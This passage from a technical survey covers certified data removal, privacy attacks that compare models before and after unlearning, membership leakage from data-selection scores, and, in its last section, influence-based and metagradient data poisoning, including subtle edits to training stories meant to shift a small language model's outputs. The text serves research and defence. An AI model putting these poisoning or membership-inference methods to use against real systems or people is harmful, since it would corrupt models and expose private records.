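The update for deleting 10 from the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 is −6/3 = −2, which moves the mean from 4 to 2, the exact mean of the other three. Guo and colleagues point out that the update is always exact for least-squares regression, because squared error has constant curvature.

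For other models the update leaves a small error, which can reveal the deleted record even though the updated model is close to the retrained one. The ordinary influence function, for instance, would move the fitted value only to 2.5, and anyone who knows the other three values could calculate the deleted 10 from that.

Guo and colleagues hide the error with noise. During the original training, they add a random slope to the loss, which shifts the fitted parameters by an unknown amount. They then calculate a limit on how large the update's error could be and make the noise large enough to cover it. The result is certified removal. For any set $T$ of possible models,

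$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{\Pr[\text{updated model is in }T]}{\Pr[\text{model retrained without the record is in }T]}\le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Epsilon works as it does in differential privacy, and some versions also allow a small δ. Errors from successive deletions add up, so the owner keeps a running total and retrains the model when the total becomes too large for the noise to mask.

With epsilon set to 1, this method allowed more than 10,000 deletions from a classifier of scene photographs before it needed retraining. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, and each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. But the records that most need deletion may use up the error allowance fastest. In a test with handwritten 3s and 8s, oddly shaped digits required the largest updates.

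### Why the guarantee weakens in deep networks

The proof requires a convex loss with a single minimum, so that the updated and retrained models approach the same parameters. Deep networks don't meet this condition, so a retrained network could have very different parameters, and no one knows a useful bound on the update's error. Guo and colleagues say their method doesn't support non-convex losses.

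Having many parameters makes records harder to remove even in simpler models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies models whose number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of records. It finds that deleting even one record takes at least two Newton steps for the model to stay accurate after the owner adds noise. Close to a minimum, each extra step greatly reduces the error, so the owner needs less noise to hide it.

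One way around these problems is to apply the update only to a network's linear last layer. This works if the earlier layers were never trained on private data. Otherwise, most of the memorization may remain. Feldman and Zhang found 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images with a memorization score above 0.25 when they trained the whole network each time, but 38 when they trained only new last layers on top of a network already trained on all the images. They conclude that most memorization happens in the earlier layers.

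Guo and colleagues deal with this by training the earlier layers with differential privacy and using certified removal only for the last layer. On photos of house numbers, with an epsilon of about 0.1 and support for ten deletions, this method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

More recent work applies the Newton update to deep models, but this doesn't by itself extend the guarantee to the whole network. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) shows that adding a random linear term to the loss leaves the form of the update unchanged, because the term doesn't affect the curvature. The derivation still starts from parameters that minimize the loss.

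### What the old model reveals

Even a perfect deletion can expose someone if an attacker has both versions of the model, just as publishing an average with and without one person can reveal that person's value. The attacker can't simply subtract one neural network from the other, but can compare their losses on a candidate record. The likelihood-ratio attack needs shadow models to estimate the loss without the record, but here the owner has supplied a real model without it. If the deletion is the only difference between the two models, the rise in loss on the deleted record is its self-influence, which tends to be largest for unusual people. Retraining from scratch adds random variation that may hide some of this signal, but updating the existing parameters does not.

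Certified removal doesn't prevent an attacker from comparing the model before and after a deletion, since it guarantees only that the new model is hard to distinguish from a retrained one. Guo and colleagues' method uses the same noise in both versions, so subtracting the old parameters from the new ones leaves exactly $H_{\text{rest}}^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, the update for the deleted record. In logistic regression, that record's gradient is proportional to its feature vector, apart from a known adjustment for regularization. An attacker who can estimate the curvature from similar data could therefore learn roughly what the record contained.

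Comparing the models from before and after removal can also expose people whose records remain. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10, unlearned 5% of the images, and used influence scores to study the change. The model's predictions tended to change less on the remaining training images than on images it had never seen, which could help an attacker tell them apart. The demonstration was small, with 100 images of each kind. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, an attack that used both models was up to 12% more accurate on remaining records than the older attack.

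An owner who runs a model as an online service can withdraw the old version after deleting a person's record, although attackers may have saved its answers. The owner can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded. Deleting the record later doesn't protect the person in those copies, and releasing the updated model lets attackers compare the two versions.

### Keeping the record but limiting its effect

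The guarantee of differentially private training holds for every possible dataset. If the owner deletes some people's records and retrains with the same settings, the same epsilon still protects each person who remains, even if the records most similar to theirs are gone. Guo and colleagues note that such a model needs no deletion step, because it already resembles one trained without the deleted record. The epsilons add up over several deletions, so covering ten people with a total epsilon of 1 requires training at an epsilon of 0.1.

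Differential privacy, like removal, reduces accuracy for rare groups. Feldman and Zhang argue that any technique that limits memorization will affect under-represented groups most, and earlier work had found this with differential privacy. Unlike removal, however, differential privacy protects everyone in the data.

Per-record privacy accounting tracks how much each record could have affected the model, given the actual size of its gradients, instead of assuming the worst case for every record. With Gaussian noise, a record whose gradient is a tenth of the maximum size allowed in training uses about a hundredth as much privacy budget in that step as a record at the maximum. This gives a formal privacy guarantee if training stops using each record when its budget runs out. A record that becomes an outlier after its neighbours are removed will have larger gradients and reach its limit sooner.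 But the outliers that a model needs to memorize will also drop out first, and publishing how much budget each record used could itself reveal private information.

Down-weighting high-risk records is a less formal way to protect them. In *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2025) used the likelihood-ratio attack to find vulnerable CIFAR-10 images, then trained with lower weights and noisier gradients for those images. They report that this cut the measured risk at least tenfold while maintaining accuracy.

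Lower weights can cause a milder form of the onion effect. In the example with the values 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, giving the 10 half its normal weight cuts its self-influence from 7.0 to 4.1 but raises that of the 9 from 4.5 to 6.8. An owner who uses this method should measure everyone's risk again, including that of people who looked safe before.

An owner could also use risk scores to choose which of its records to train on. Mesana and colleagues suggest this kind of privacy-aware selection but don't test it. It would remove records before training, so it could expose neighbouring records in the same way.

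| Approach | Formal guarantee? | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without a record | Exact, provided the record did not affect which others the owner removed | The removed person, in the new model |
| Newton update with noise | Yes, for linear models with a suitable convex loss | The removed person, in the updated model |
| Influence-based unlearning of a whole deep network | Generally none | The removed person, to an uncertain degree |
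| Differentially private training | Yes | Everyone in the data |
| Per-record accounting with enforced budgets | Yes | Everyone, up to their own budget |
| Down-weighting or targeted noise | No, only lower measured risk | The chosen records, possibly at their neighbours' expense |
| Risk-aware selection | No, and untested | Uncertain |

The condition in the first row matters when the owner removes records by score. If the owner scores the whole dataset together, a record that is later dropped can still affect which other records stay.

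Lower measured risk may not be enough for regulators. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of July 2026, data is anonymous only if the chance of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that most attack tests combine many records and show little about any one person. For example, if a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, a few real identifications among 1,000 training records would be hard to distinguish from chance. Brännvall and colleagues leave open whether prevention during training, followed by a test before release, is better than unlearning followed by a new test. If the owner plans to publish the parameters, only protection applied before release can cover every copy.

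## Does private data stay private when it only guides data selection?

Private records can leak even when a developer uses them only to choose which public data to train on. Differential privacy can prevent this, but it needs far more noise when there are few private records, which is when developers most want to select data this way. There is much less evidence that attackers can detect records a developer considered and rejected.

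### Choosing public data with private records

Suppose again that a hospital uses its patients' records only to choose public training data. Its target set is a few hundred scans of a rare disease, and it trains a model on the public images with the highest relevance scores. It may think it can safely publish the model, the list of chosen images or even the scores.

When a hospital uses private patient scans to select public images for training, adding one patient's scan can change a public image's score. That can change whether the hospital selects the image, which can change the trained model. Some information is lost at each step, so the scores are usually the easiest to attack and the model the hardest. Wahdany and colleagues point out that developers routinely publish selected datasets, that some also publish quality scores, and that companies sell data selection as a service.

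The risk depends heavily on how the hospital computes the scores. One common method converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. A public image's score is its similarity to the nearest private image:

$$s(x)=\max_{t\in T}\,\text{sim}(x,t),$$

where $T$ is the target set and a similarity of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose a public image's published score is its highest similarity to any scan in the target set. The image is 0.9 similar to Ann's scan, 0.6 similar to Ben's and less similar to everyone else's, and an attacker who has the scans can calculate these figures. If the score is 0.9, Ann's scan must be in the target set. If it is 0.6, Ben's scan must be in the set and Ann's can't be, because hers would have raised the score to 0.9. The attacker learns nothing about Ben from a score of 0.9, since his scan would not have changed it.

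When adapted for data selection, TRAK scores a public image by averaging its estimated usefulness over all $n$ private records. A person's record that would give an image a score of 0.9 on its own contributes only 0.9/$n$ to the average, which is 0.009 with 100 records and 0.000036 with 25,000.

If the attacker sees exact scores, averaging protects people less than this suggests. Suppose Ann's, Ben's and Cara's records would contribute 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the attacker knows that the hospital used two of the three. The possible averages are 0.75 for Ann and Ben, 0.55 for Ann and Cara, and 0.4 for Ben and Cara, so a single score identifies both people. With thousands of candidates, many combinations give almost the same average, but if the hospital publishes millions of scores, each one gives the attacker another equation that can help rule out combinations.

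### What the scores reveal

Wahdany and colleagues scored a pool of 12.8 million public images for six target datasets, including everyday photographs, satellite pictures and microscope images of tissue. In each test, they used a random subset of the candidate records for the selection, and the attacker had to work out which records were in the subset.

Their attack on nearest-neighbour scores applies the reasoning about Ann and Ben to the whole pool. Each public image counts in favour of the candidate whose similarity matches its score, and against every candidate whose similarity is higher. The attack worked as well as a hypothetical one with perfect knowledge of how each private image affected the scores. It also took little computation, because the attacker had to run the selection method only once and train no models. With a target set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack on published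 scores identified 98.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

Exposure varied greatly between datasets, because a private image affects the scores only if it is the nearest one to some public image. In STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, 34% of the private images were not the nearest to any public image. In the tissue dataset, the figure was 98%, so most of its images were safe from this attack. A hospital couldn't rely on this, however, because one new public image that resembled Ben's scan could expose him. Larger target sets had a smaller share of exposed records, but those records were as exposed as the ones in smaller sets.

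With TRAK, the size of the target set mattered more. Attacks on its scores found every member of a target set of 1,000. Wahdany and colleagues describe the attacks as close to guessing for large sets, although in their separate experiment with 25,000 CIFAR-10 targets, an attack that solved for all memberships at once had an AUROC of about 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5.

The number of equations may explain part of the difference. TRAK shortened each gradient to 32,768 numbers, so even 12.8 million scores contain at most 32,768 independent equations. That can be enough to solve for 25,000 unknown memberships, but not for 50,000. One experimental result fits this explanation, since attacks on TRAK became much less successful when the gradients were shortened to fewer than about 1,000 numbers. If this explanation is right, a hospital with a few thousand patients can't rely on averaging alone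 to protect them.

### What the chosen data reveals

If the hospital publishes only the list of chosen images, the attacker learns whether each score was above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.7, the public image in the example is chosen only if Ann's scan is in the target set. With a cutoff of 0.5, either Ann's scan or Ben's would be enough, so the attacker can't tell which of them is in the set.

An attacker can still combine evidence from the whole list. The attack by Wahdany and colleagues starts with a guess at the target set, runs the selection method on it, and compares the result with the published list. It then revises the guess until the two lists nearly match, usually after about ten rounds. They report that, for nearest-neighbour selection, this recovered all the private images that affected any score. Images that affect no scores remain hidden, and several target sets can produce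 the same list, so an attacker can't always be certain which one was used.

Both attacks need the full public pool. A hospital that selected data from a private or licensed pool would be harder to attack, although the pool's suppliers would still have it.

### What the finished model reveals

An attacker can learn very little about any one private record from a model trained on hundreds of thousands of selected images. To get a usable signal, the attacker has to plant samples in the public pool before the selection takes place. Each sample is designed to be selected only if a particular person's record is in the target set, and to teach the model an odd association that the attacker can later test for with a few queries. This is possible because people can add content to the public web pages from which developers collect data, but the attacker must decide in advance which people to target.

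When nearest-neighbour selection used a target set of 100 satellite images, the attack identified up to 21.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate. TRAK leaked more than nearest-neighbour selection for small target sets, but much less for large ones.

These figures probably overstate the attack's success. Training a new model for every test would have taken too much computation, so Wahdany and colleagues tested the two halves of the attack separately. They first trained some models and found that five planted samples left a detectable trace even among a million training images. For the main results, they checked only whether the selection method had chosen the planted samples. The 21.4% is therefore accurate only if the attacker can always tell from a model whether it was trained on the planted samples.

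That assumption is weaker for TRAK, where the trace varied more between models. The models also went through their training images at least ten times, and the trace grew stronger with more passes. A large model trained only once on most of its data might reveal less.

If an attacker tested 10,000 people, 100 of them in the target set, the same error rates would give about 21 correct identifications and 99 false ones. The attack is a bigger threat to someone the attacker already has reason to suspect was a patient.

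### Adding noise to the selection

Wahdany and colleagues made differentially private versions of both methods. For nearest-neighbour selection, they add noise to every similarity before taking the largest. For TRAK, they limit the size of each private record's gradient and add noise to the average gradient. They also tested a third method, which scores public images by their similarity to the average private embedding. The table shows the share of members identified from the scores at a 1% false-positive rate, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 targets.

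| Epsilon | Nearest neighbour | Average embedding | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 1.6% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Random guessing would identify 1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, so an epsilon of 10 stopped these attacks almost completely. But an epsilon of 10 or more guarantees almost no privacy. Even at 10, an attack could identify more than 99.99% of members at the same false-positive rate without violating the guarantee. The low detection rates are therefore evidence only about the attacks tested, and a better attack might identify many more members.

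A better attack on the noisy nearest-neighbour scores is probably possible. The attack that Wahdany and colleagues describe uses only the most informative public image for each private record, and they calibrated it on selections without noise. An attacker who knew about the noise could calibrate for it and combine many public images to average some of it out.

The stated epsilon also covers only one released nearest-neighbour score. Publishing 12.8 million scores, each with its own noise, gives a far weaker guarantee for the whole list. The standard proof of the noise formula also covers only epsilons up to about 1. TRAK and the average embedding avoid the first problem because the developer adds noise to one average and can then score any number of public images without using the private records again.

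How much the noise reduces the usefulness of the selection is unsettled. Wahdany and colleagues leave a thorough study to future work, but their noise formula suggests that the loss could be large. The formula is the standard bound for Gaussian noise given earlier, with a largest possible change of 2. For a single nearest-neighbour score and a δ of 0.00001, it requires a standard deviation of about 9.7/ε. At an ε of 100, this is about 0.1, which is small compared with the gap of 0.3 between Ann and Ben. At an ε of 10, it is about 1, and the largest of 1,000 such noise values is typically around 3. Similarities can only range from −1 to 1, so the scores and the resulting selection would depend mostly on chance.

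The noise added to an average embedding shrinks as the target set grows. The embeddings in these experiments have 768 numbers, and the average has a length of at most 1. At an epsilon of 1, the noise would have a typical length of 2.7 for 100 private records, 0.27 for 1,000 and 0.027 for 10,000. A large hospital network could therefore get a strong guarantee with little distortion, while a clinic with 100 patients would select data almost at random.

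Even without noise, averaging can lead to poor selections. If half of a hospital's images are chest X-rays and half are photographs of skin, the average may not resemble either, and the public images closest to it may be useless for both.

### Private selection that works in practice

Other designs give stronger guarantees and have evidence that the selected data is useful. In *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning*, Yu, Gopi and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier with differential privacy to distinguish private emails from public web text. They then used it to score all the public text and kept the passages that looked most like emails. Only the classifier uses the private data during selection, so its privacy guarantee covers every score it produces.

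The selection had an epsilon of 0.7. At a 1% false positive rate, any attack on the scores, the chosen text or a model trained only on that text can therefore identify at most about 2% of members. Yu and colleagues then also trained the model on the emails themselves with differential privacy, which raised the overall epsilon to 7.3 and removed most of that protection.

The selection made small models noticeably better. An 82-million-parameter model matched a 124-million-parameter model that had trained on ordinary web text before learning from the emails. The improvement held at overall epsilons from 2.3 to 10.9. Yu and colleagues also report that the method has since helped train an industrial text-prediction model.

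This is good evidence that private selection can be worthwhile, but it comes from an experiment with about 56,000 private passages, many more than a small clinic would have. The guarantee also protects only one 256-token passage at a time. Someone who wrote hundreds of the emails would have weaker protection, so the developers of a real system would need to limit how much each person contributes.

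Another design reverses the nearest-neighbour search by having each private record vote for its closest candidate, instead of finding the closest private record for each public image. As *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) describes it, the developer adds noise to the vote counts and uses only the noisy counts to make the next set of candidates. In the earlier example, Ann could change one count by one vote, whereas with nearest-neighbour scoring she might change thousands of scores.

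Apple uses a version of this to make synthetic emails more like real ones. It generates messages without looking at anyone's mail and sends their embeddings to the devices of some users who have opted in. Each device compares them with a small sample of recent emails and reports which synthetic message is closest, adding noise to hide its true choice. Apple learns which synthetic messages are popular across the devices, but the emails never leave the devices. Apple does not give an epsilon in its description, so outsiders can't judge from it how strong the privacy guarantee is.

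Voting works best with a short list of candidates. With 12.8 million candidates, noise alone would push the counts of about 17,000 that received no votes more than three standard deviations above zero. If the private data came from a clinic with 100 patients, these could easily outnumber the candidates that received real votes. *PE-means* (2026), which uses the same kind of vote to group private data into clusters, warns that false votes for points far from the data can pull the clusters in the wrong direction.

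### Removing the most exposed records

A hospital might prefer to drop the few private records that affect the most scores. Wahdany and colleagues tried this on two CIFAR-10 target sets. They removed the most vulnerable 5% of records, repeated the selection and attacked the remaining records.

For nearest-neighbour selection, removal made the attack much more successful, a strong case of the privacy onion effect. The removed 5% had set the scores of 31% of the public pool, and other private images then set those scores instead. In the earlier example, removing Ann's scan lowers the public image's score from 0.9 to 0.6, which reveals Ben. More than 80% of the target images became more vulnerable, including 1.8% that had previously affected no scores. Removing a random 5% made little difference.

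TRAK showed no onion effect, but removing the most vulnerable records didn't make the attack less successful either. The attack's AUROC was 0.940 after that removal and 0.944 after a random removal. Both were higher than before any removal, because each remaining record makes up a larger share of the average when the target set is smaller.

### Can an attacker detect rejected records?

So far, the private records have guided the choice of public data. A developer may also choose among private records, for instance by training on only the most informative 20% of a hospital's files. *CoLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether attackers can detect files that were considered but not selected. The fact that a person's file was considered can itself be sensitive if the files came from HIV screening or credit applications. Someone who knows how the selection works may also be able to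 guess why it rejected a person's file.

Li and colleagues divide records into those the developer trained on, those the developer considered and rejected, and outside records the developer never considered. Their attack assumes that a selection method keeps favouring the same kinds of record. The attacker runs the method on many overlapping groups of records and gives each record a higher score the more often the method picks it. If the attacker doesn't know the selection method, a second version of the attack groups similar records and gives high scores to those that are consistently near the centre of a group.

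The table gives average AUROCs for nine selection methods on CIFAR-10, when the attacker knows the method.

| Share of records kept | Considered or outside: *CoLA* | Considered or outside: likelihood-ratio attack | Trained on or not: *CoLA* | Trained on or not: likelihood-ratio attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
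| 80% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The likelihood-ratio attack used only eight shadow models, while stronger tests use hundreds, so the comparison overstates *CoLA*'s advantage. On images, *CoLA*'s lead over the other attacks fell to about five percentage points when the attacker didn't know the selection method. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it still had an AUROC above 0.8 for detecting whether a text had been considered for selection, while the other attacks were close to random guessing.

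### Leakage or a difference between groups?

*CoLA* computes its scores from the records themselves and from selection methods or embedding models that the attacker runs. It uses neither the output of the model under attack nor the developer's chosen subset, so its scores can't measure what either one leaks.

Suppose a developer considers 1,000 scans and keeps the 200 clearest. Anyone who knows that a clear scan was among the 1,000 can guess that the developer kept it. Such guesses might explain much of *CoLA*'s success at detecting training records, and they are a real risk if the attacker already knows whose scans were considered. But clarity doesn't help an attacker tell whether a scan was among the 1,000, unless those scans were clearer than scans outside that group.

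If the considered and outside records were random samples from the same source, a score that used only the records would have an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.97 therefore means either the groups differed or information about group membership entered the calculation in some other way, so it does not show that selection leaked the information.

In many tests of membership inference, members can be told from non-members without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight published test sets and beat the best reported attack on each without looking at any model. In one set, the members were Wikipedia texts about events before 2017 and the non-members were about events from 2023 onwards. A classifier that only counted words mostly learned to tell old text from new, and it found 94.7% of members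 at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best attack that used a model.

The Pythia experiment used arXiv and PubMed texts from MIMIR, a collection of texts that the model trained on (members) and texts that it did not (non-members). MIMIR excludes non-members that overlap too much with the training data, because such texts are hard to classify as unseen. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that members are easier to distinguish from non-members when the two groups overlap less. Stricter filtering can therefore create a detectable difference between them. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MIMIR, warns researchers against creating such differences by accident.

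In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier using only word counts could tell members from non-members in MIMIR. With mild filtering, which *CoLA* also used, it performed at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 on arXiv and 0.51 on PubMed. With much stricter filtering than either of *CoLA*'s settings, the AUROC rose to 0.73 and 0.78. Meeus and colleagues caution that a result near 0.5 doesn't rule out differences that a word count would miss.

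Li and colleagues expect a successful attack to at least beat word counting, and in their language experiments only *CoLA* did. This is a reasonable test for an attack that uses a model. But *CoLA* also works without the model, so beating a word count shows only that it is better at finding differences between the texts. The filtering in this experiment removed texts from the comparison group, not from Pythia's training data, so it couldn't have left a trace in the model.

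*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a stricter check, which repeats the attack on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data and counts only the improvement over that result as evidence of leakage. *CoLA*'s scores would be the same for both models, so its improvement would be zero.

The main experiments on target sets don't have this flaw because Wahdany and colleagues chose the private records at random from the candidates. An attacker who looked only at the records would do no better than guessing. The attacks succeeded because they used the published scores, the chosen subset or the selection of planted samples.

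A similar experiment could test whether rejected records leak. Researchers would add a record to the candidates in a random half of the runs, then check whether an attacker could tell from the chosen subset or the final model whether it had been added, even when the selection had rejected it. Such a leak is plausible because a rejected record can affect which others the developer keeps. For example, a method that avoids near-duplicates might skip one record because it resembles another. Training the final model with differential privacy would not fully protect rejected records, because the usual guarantee applies only after the developer has chosen the records. To protect everyone whose records the developer considered, the guarantee would have to include the selection.

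## Can influence estimates be used to poison a model?

Influence estimates have helped researchers poison small image classifiers and recommender systems, sometimes with changes that people can't see. They have worked much less well on language models, except for choosing which fine-tuning examples to rewrite. Simpler attacks often do as much damage, so attribution is mainly useful to an attacker for hiding the purpose of the changes.

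### Choosing data for its effect on training

Poisoning is an optimization problem with another one inside it. The developer chooses the parameters that best fit the training data, and the attacker chooses some of that data so that the resulting parameters misbehave:

$$\max_{P}\ f\big(\hat\theta(P)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\hat\theta(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}L(\theta;\,C\cup P).$$

Here $C$ is the clean data, $P$ is the poisoned data and $f$ measures the misbehaviour. The attacker affects $f$ only through training, so the obvious way to test a change to the data is to train a new model. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so testing a change to each number in 45,000 images separately would take about 138 million training runs.

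An influence function avoids the retraining. From a model that the attacker already has, it estimates how a small edit δ to a training example $z$ would change $f$:

$$\Delta f\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\big[\nabla_z\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta.$$

The term in square brackets, the only new one, measures how much the example's gradient changes when someone edits the example. The attacker can compute the other terms once and reuse them for every training example.

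In the earlier regression example, three people had an input of 1 and an outcome of 1, a fourth had an input of 3 and an outcome of 7, and the model predicted twice the input. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the prediction for a new person, whose input is 2, from 4 to 5. According to the formula, editing the fourth person's outcome changes the fit three times as much as the same edit to anyone else's. The attacker could raise the fourth outcome from 7 to 9, but would have to raise one of the others from 1 to 7 to get the same result. The formula is exact here because the fit is a weighted sum of the outcomes. For a neural network it is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the edits get larger.

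### Early attacks on simpler models

Koh and Liang demonstrated the attack in their 2017 paper. They trained a classifier on 1,800 pictures to tell dogs from fish. For each of 591 test pictures it classified correctly, they tried to reverse the prediction by altering training pictures in ways a person couldn't see. Altering one training picture was enough for 57% of the test pictures, two for 77%, and ten for all but one.

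Koh and Liang also tried to make the model misclassify 30 photos of Koh's dog at once. Changing a single training picture reversed 16 of the predictions. That picture showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training picture.

This model was an easy target because Koh and Liang retrained only its last layer, which was linear, using 2,048 numbers per picture from a pre-trained network, as in the Dog/Fish privacy attacks. Each picture also had more numbers than there were training pictures, so one picture could push the model in a direction that the others did little to constrain. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

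Measured in pixels, the changes were less than 1% of the average distance between a picture and the centre of its class. Measured in the 2,048 features the network computes from each picture, they were about as large as the average distance, so a developer who checked those features might notice them.

Koh and Liang point out that their method is mathematically equivalent to gradient-based poisoning attacks that other researchers had published since 2012 without using the idea of influence. An early one of these attacks, on a classifier of handwritten digits, needed obvious changes to the training images.

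Many developers discard unusual data before training, which can defeat attacks that aren't designed to evade this filtering. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five common filters, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of the data in every class. They assumed that the attacker knew the clean data, the training procedure and the test examples, and could add poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data.

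One influence-based attack raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 21% and that of a classifier that told dogs from fish from 1% to 8%. It had almost no effect on a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Automatic filters that look for isolated examples missed the poison because the poisoned examples resembled one another. A human reviewer might have noticed the poisoned emails, which were only lists of word counts and might not match any sentence that a person would write.

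Other attacks worked better than influence functions even on these linear classifiers. Koh and colleagues also tried a method that first chooses bad target parameters and then searches for data that would produce them. It took 27 seconds to reach a 17% error rate on the spam data, while the influence attack took 286 minutes even with a graphics processor. The influence attack was too slow to run on a set of 25,000 film reviews, where faster attacks raised the error rate from 12% to as much as 29%.

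Recommender systems are easier to reach, because anyone can open accounts and submit ratings. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) studied an attacker who creates fake users to promote one item. The attack uses an influence function to find the real users whose ratings most affect the item's predicted scores, then designs the fake ratings to get the item recommended to those users. On data from the review site Yelp, adding fake users equal to 0.5% of the total got a randomly chosen item recommended to 150 times as many real users as before the attack.

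That figure depends on how often the item appeared before the attack. If one user in 10,000 had seen it, the attack would raise this to 150 in 10,000, or 1.5%. Fang and colleagues found that the attack still worked when the attacker knew only part of the system, and that a classifier trained to spot fake users missed a large fraction of them. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) later applied influence functions to recommenders that use the order of a person's activity, and its attack outperformed the alternatives it was tested against.

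### Subtle edits to images and text

*Infusion*, the 2026 study by Rosser and colleagues, extends the approach to networks trained in full and to language models. The attacker has complete access to a proxy model and a representative sample of the training data, and can edit 100 to 200 training documents, but can't control the order of the training data or any later training. The attack uses EK-FAC to find influential examples already in the data, then makes small changes to them, whereas most attacks on language models add explicit examples of the behaviour they are meant to cause.

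In the main experiment, Rosser and colleagues used a small network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They tried to make it assign each of 200 test images to each of the ten classes in turn, which gave 2,000 trials, and they edited 100 training images in each trial. The target class became more likely in every trial, by an average of 23 percentage points, and the share of trials in which it was the network's top prediction rose from 10% to 37%.

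The starting figure is 10% because one of the ten targets for each image was the class the network already predicted. In the other 1,800 trials, the attack always had some effect, but it changed the top prediction to the target only 547 times (30%).

The influence scores clearly helped. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, and the attack was much weaker when it edited randomly chosen images instead of influential ones. But a cruder attack, which replaced the 100 influential images with copies of the test image labelled as the target class, worked better. The subtle edits have an advantage only if the developer would notice 100 copies of one mislabelled picture.

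The timing of the experiment also favoured the attacker. The network trained on clean data for nine of its ten passes and on the edited images only in the last. Training on the edited images for more passes generally weakened the effect. Influence estimates describe small changes around a finished model, and a network that restarts from an earlier point can end up with quite different parameters. An attacker who edits public data would usually need the poison to work from the beginning of training.

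Rosser and colleagues designed edits on each of two types of network and tested them on the other type. The edits transferred better in one direction than the other. For some pairs of classes, the target's probability rose by 20 to 50 percentage points on the other network. These figures are the best results from three test images per pair, so a typical edit would have transferred less well.

The attack was weaker still on language models. One test used a model with about 5 million parameters that had learned a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The attack tried to make the model shift letters by the wrong number of places. In an example with a 29-letter alphabet, it made the wrong shift more likely, but the model still gave a high probability to the right one. Rosser and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly strengthens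 tendencies that a model already has. An outsider also could not carry out the attack as tested, because it changed the numbers that represent each letter inside the model instead of the text itself.

The other test used real text. The attack edited 100 of the 2.1 million short children's stories used to train an 8-million-parameter model. The goal was to make the model predict one animal's name where another belonged, such as "cat" instead of "bee". Across 90 pairs of animals, the chosen animal's probability usually rose, and it rose more than the other animals' probabilities did. But the model's top prediction changed in only about 0.1% of cases. As with the edited images, the model saw the edited stories only near the end of training.

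The edits to the text were also easy to notice. They changed about a tenth of each story, and in one the opening words "Once upon a time there was" became "Once upon a stern there one". Rosser and colleagues suggest that such attacks could evade filters that look for toxic or improbable text, because the edits needn't resemble the target behaviour. Better versions of the attack may do so, but a filter for improbable text would probably catch this story.

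### Following an edit through training

The weak results might be due to errors in the influence estimates rather than the networks' resistance to poisoning. Results from a more exact method support this explanation, at least for images.

A metagradient traces the effect of an edit through every step of the actual training run. Suppose a model estimates the mean of the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. It starts at 0 and moves half the remaining distance to the mean in each of two training steps, reaching 2 and then 3. If someone changes the 10 to 11, the mean becomes 4.25 and training ends at 3.1875, so the true effect of the edit is 0.1875. The influence function gives 0.25, because it is calculated as if training continued all the way to the mean.

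Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solved two problems with using metagradients on large networks. Calculating metagradients directly requires the model's state after every training step, which is too much to store. They saved only some states and recreated the others by rerunning parts of the training. They also found that metagradients for ordinary training were often infinite or useless, because small changes to the data had erratic effects. They therefore modified the network to respond more smoothly, which slightly reduced its accuracy.

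They then tried to lower a network's accuracy on all images, which is harder than changing one prediction. They altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%), which cut accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same constraints. That attack, like the 27-second method for spam, chooses a bad model first and then looks for data that would produce it. Its inventors had reported a larger drop, but they had allowed pixel values that no real image could contain.

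An attacker can't make a developer use the smoother network, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained an ordinary one on the poisoned images. Poisoning reduced its accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. The poison was also effective throughout training. At each stage of the attack, they trained a new network from random starting weights, with the data in a new random order.

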